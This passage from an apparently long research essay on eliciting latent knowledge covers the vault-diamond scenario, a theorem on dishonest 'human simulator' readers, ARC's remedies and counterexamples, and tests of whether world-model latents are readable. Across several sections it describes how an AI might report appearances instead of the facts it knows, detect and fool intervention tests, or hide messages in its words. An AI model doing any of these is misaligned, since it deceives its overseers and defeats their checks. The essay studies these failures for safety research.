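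Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, and study training that judges an agent only by how well it performs. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, such training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator.

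The title overstates the result. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest readers are likely, and it doesn't cover training that examines the agent's internal states. The theorem also makes the problem easier by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies mapping between the two descriptions as the core difficulty.

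### What decoders and narrators would report

A decoder trained on camera images should draw the diamond, because the camera will show it. The picture would also pass most of the usual tests, since a second decoder would draw the same diamond and the real camera image would later match it. One of the main advantages of an imagined future over a written motive is that researchers can check it against later events, but that check fails if the event fools the camera too.

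A system that describes decoded pictures has the same limitation. In Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's robot, Gemini describes Dreamer's decoded rollouts. It receives only $V(z)$, so it can't report a theft that leaves no trace in the picture. FOREWARN reads the latent states and could in principle report the theft. But its training sentences were handwritten, and if the writers described only what they could see, a human simulator would fit them just as well.

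Somniloquy is in a better position because its narrator looks up the simulator's true state. If the training episodes included hidden thefts, the narrator would label them correctly, while a human simulator would get them wrong. Probes trained on simulator labels have the same advantage.

The difficulty is getting from the simulator to the real world. In *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, the Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. If developers also train the world model on real data, a reader that was honest in simulation may not stay honest.

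### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat ELK as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to defeat the method. The counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail. ARC later invited proposals from the public, received 197 and awarded 32 prizes. These are some of the main ideas from the report and the contest:

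| Remedy | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have the person who staged a theft label it | That person knows about tricks an observer would miss | The reader simulates a better observer, who still misses tricks no human understands |
| Give labellers AI assistants | They can recognise more tricks | The predictor may learn facts faster than assistants can explain them |
| Penalise complex readers | Looking up one fact should be simpler than simulating a person | Translating from a huge, unfamiliar world model may be more complex |
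| Penalise slow readers | The predictor has already worked out what happened | Simulating a person may still be faster than searching a huge model |
| Require similar answers for similar latents | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once a trick becomes invisible | A tiny change in the latent may stand for a large change in the world |
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers should be useful | The reader can hide useful information in its choice of words |

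Another remedy is to train the reader to answer early. The predictor may compute that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show. A direct translator could then answer immediately, while a human simulator would have to wait for the predicted video. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, then takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, a reader can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, even before the predictor has determined whether the theft takes place. A reader trained to answer early could therefore learn to answer "yes" at that point.

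For the same reason, a reader could still become a human simulator even if Dreamer's decoded pictures were hidden from it. The latent state contains everything the decoder needs to draw those pictures, so the reader could work out what a person would see.

One prize-winning proposal uses causal interventions. The experimenter finds the smallest edit to the latent state that makes the reader answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, runs the model forward and asks people whether the reader's other answers still make sense. A human simulator might fail this test, because an edit that changes what people believe about the diamond need not produce a coherent world without it. ARC's counterexample is a reader that monitors one part of the latent state for signs of editing and, when it detects an edit, describes what a person would expect if the diamond were gone. Experimenters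 could make the test harder to pass this way by also measuring something the reader doesn't produce, such as the agent's actions.

Christiano, one of the report's three authors, thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and the team hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Five years after the report, Friedl and colleagues offer no solution but describe several lines of work. Researchers have built benchmarks for detecting tampered measurements, and they have built language models with planted knowledge to test elicitation methods. Others have tried to read a model's beliefs from its activations, including with activation oracles. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such tools to provide feedback during training, which their theorem does not rule out.

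### Writing the objective down

Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA, argues that agents will be easier to steer if they plan to meet explicit objectives. In his 2022 design, an agent predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those with the lowest cost. Designers write part of the cost function, and training can't change that part. A learned critic estimates future costs.

If the wine robot takes the direct route because the penalty for a spill is only 30 points, its designers can raise the penalty to 100, and it will take the detour on its next trip without retraining. A trained Dreamer agent would need to learn a new policy. Writing the penalty as an explicit formula also partly answers the objection that goals lie outside the world model, because an inspector can read it.

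In a 2023 reply, Steven Byrnes argued that LeCun's paper doesn't specify the built-in cost in enough detail, and that nobody knew how to write one that would reliably keep a capable agent under control. The AI in the vault, for example, already plans toward an explicit objective, but that objective is a learned score for videos. If a planner like LeWorldModel's were given a photograph of the diamond as its goal, it would score a perfect fake as highly as the real diamond.

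The designers could instead penalise any plan for which a reader reports that the diamond is gone. The formula would then be easy to read, but its safety would depend on whether the reader is a direct translator. The search also looks for plans that score well, so it tends to find the reader's mistakes. Suppose the planner considers 5,000 plans that would lose the diamond, and the reader independently passes each one by mistake with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that at least one gets through is

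$$
1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99\%.
$$

Learned costs and critics can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous if two different goals lead to the same best behaviour in it. Training in such an environment can produce an agent that is competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Writing down the objective removes this ambiguity only for the parts that designers can specify without a learned reader.

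### Training latents to be readable

Developers could also train the world model itself to be easier to read. Somniloquy does this by default, because its translation loss trains Dreamer's latent states as well as the translator. Barker and Leonetti weighted that loss to be about as large as the image reconstruction loss, so it may affect the latent states considerably.

Suppose a latent state contains a number $u$ that records whether the stove is lit, and the actor and the dynamics predictor both use it. The translation loss might make $u$ easier for an inspector to read. It might instead add a second number, $v$, that only the translator uses. The translator's sentences would then be accurate as long as $u$ and $v$ matched. In an unfamiliar kitchen the two could differ, and the robot might act as if the stove were lit while the translator output "the stove is off".

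Barker and Leonetti's results don't distinguish these effects. The translations were about as good without the loss, so the words were already recoverable. The agent's apparently higher reward in the kitchen and steadier performance in the gridworld with teleporters suggest that the policy benefited from the changed latents. But the loss may have improved the representation in general, without making the policy rely on the facts in the sentences.

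The danger grows if developers also reward or penalise what the sentences say. If they penalised every translation that mentioned a spill, and the penalty could change the latents, the model might learn to represent spills in a way the translator can't describe. Training on written reasoning carries a similar risk. Stopping the translation loss at the translator, as in Barker and Leonetti's comparison version, keeps training from changing the latents in this way. But a policy rewarded for its translations could still seek out states that the translator gets wrong.

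Requiring a particular format can also reduce performance. In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*, a navigation model collided in 18.05% of episodes when it didn't predict future states. Training it to predict them in its own latent space lowered the rate to 13.45%, but training it to predict the features of an existing image encoder raised it to 22.00%. Those features weren't designed for human readers, so this result doesn't show how much a human-readable format would reduce performance.

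Commenters on *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* discuss a world model written in a mix of human language, equations and computer code. One of them predicts that its words would drift from their ordinary meanings and that the text could come to contain hidden messages. Preventing this might require so much text that the model would be impractical to use.

To find out what the translation loss does, researchers could train several pairs of Dreamer agents that differ only in whether the loss reaches the latents. They would then freeze the world models and run these tests:

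| Test | If the latents are more readable | If they are only easier to narrate |
|---|---|---|
| Train new probes for facts the narrator never mentions | Scores rise | Scores stay the same or fall |
| Edit the directions the translator uses | Predictions and actions change to match the new sentence | Only the sentence changes |
| Patch in a state where the stove is lit, leaving those directions alone | The sentence changes too | Predictions and actions change, but the sentence doesn't |
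| Make appearances differ from the facts | Sentences follow the facts | Sentences follow appearances |

New probes are important because the original translator has adapted to the latents it was trained with. The navigation model's decoders are a useful precedent, since they recovered occupancy even though no training loss targeted it. But higher probe scores could mean only that the latents contain more information, so the edits are needed to show that the agent uses what the translator reads. The patching test also assumes that the translator's directions can be separated from the rest. If they can't, that is some evidence that the translator and the agent share a representation.

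For the last test, the researchers could build the vault in a simulator and use a narrator that describes only what the camera shows. Training would include thefts in plain view but no fakes. In the test episodes, the camera would show a thief entering with a fake diamond, and the later frames would look normal. A probe trained on the simulator's true state would first check whether the latents still record the theft. If they do and the translator's output describes the diamond as safe, the translator is behaving like a human simulator. If this happens more often when the translation loss shapes the latents, the training has made the agent harder to inspect, even though it is now easier to narrate.
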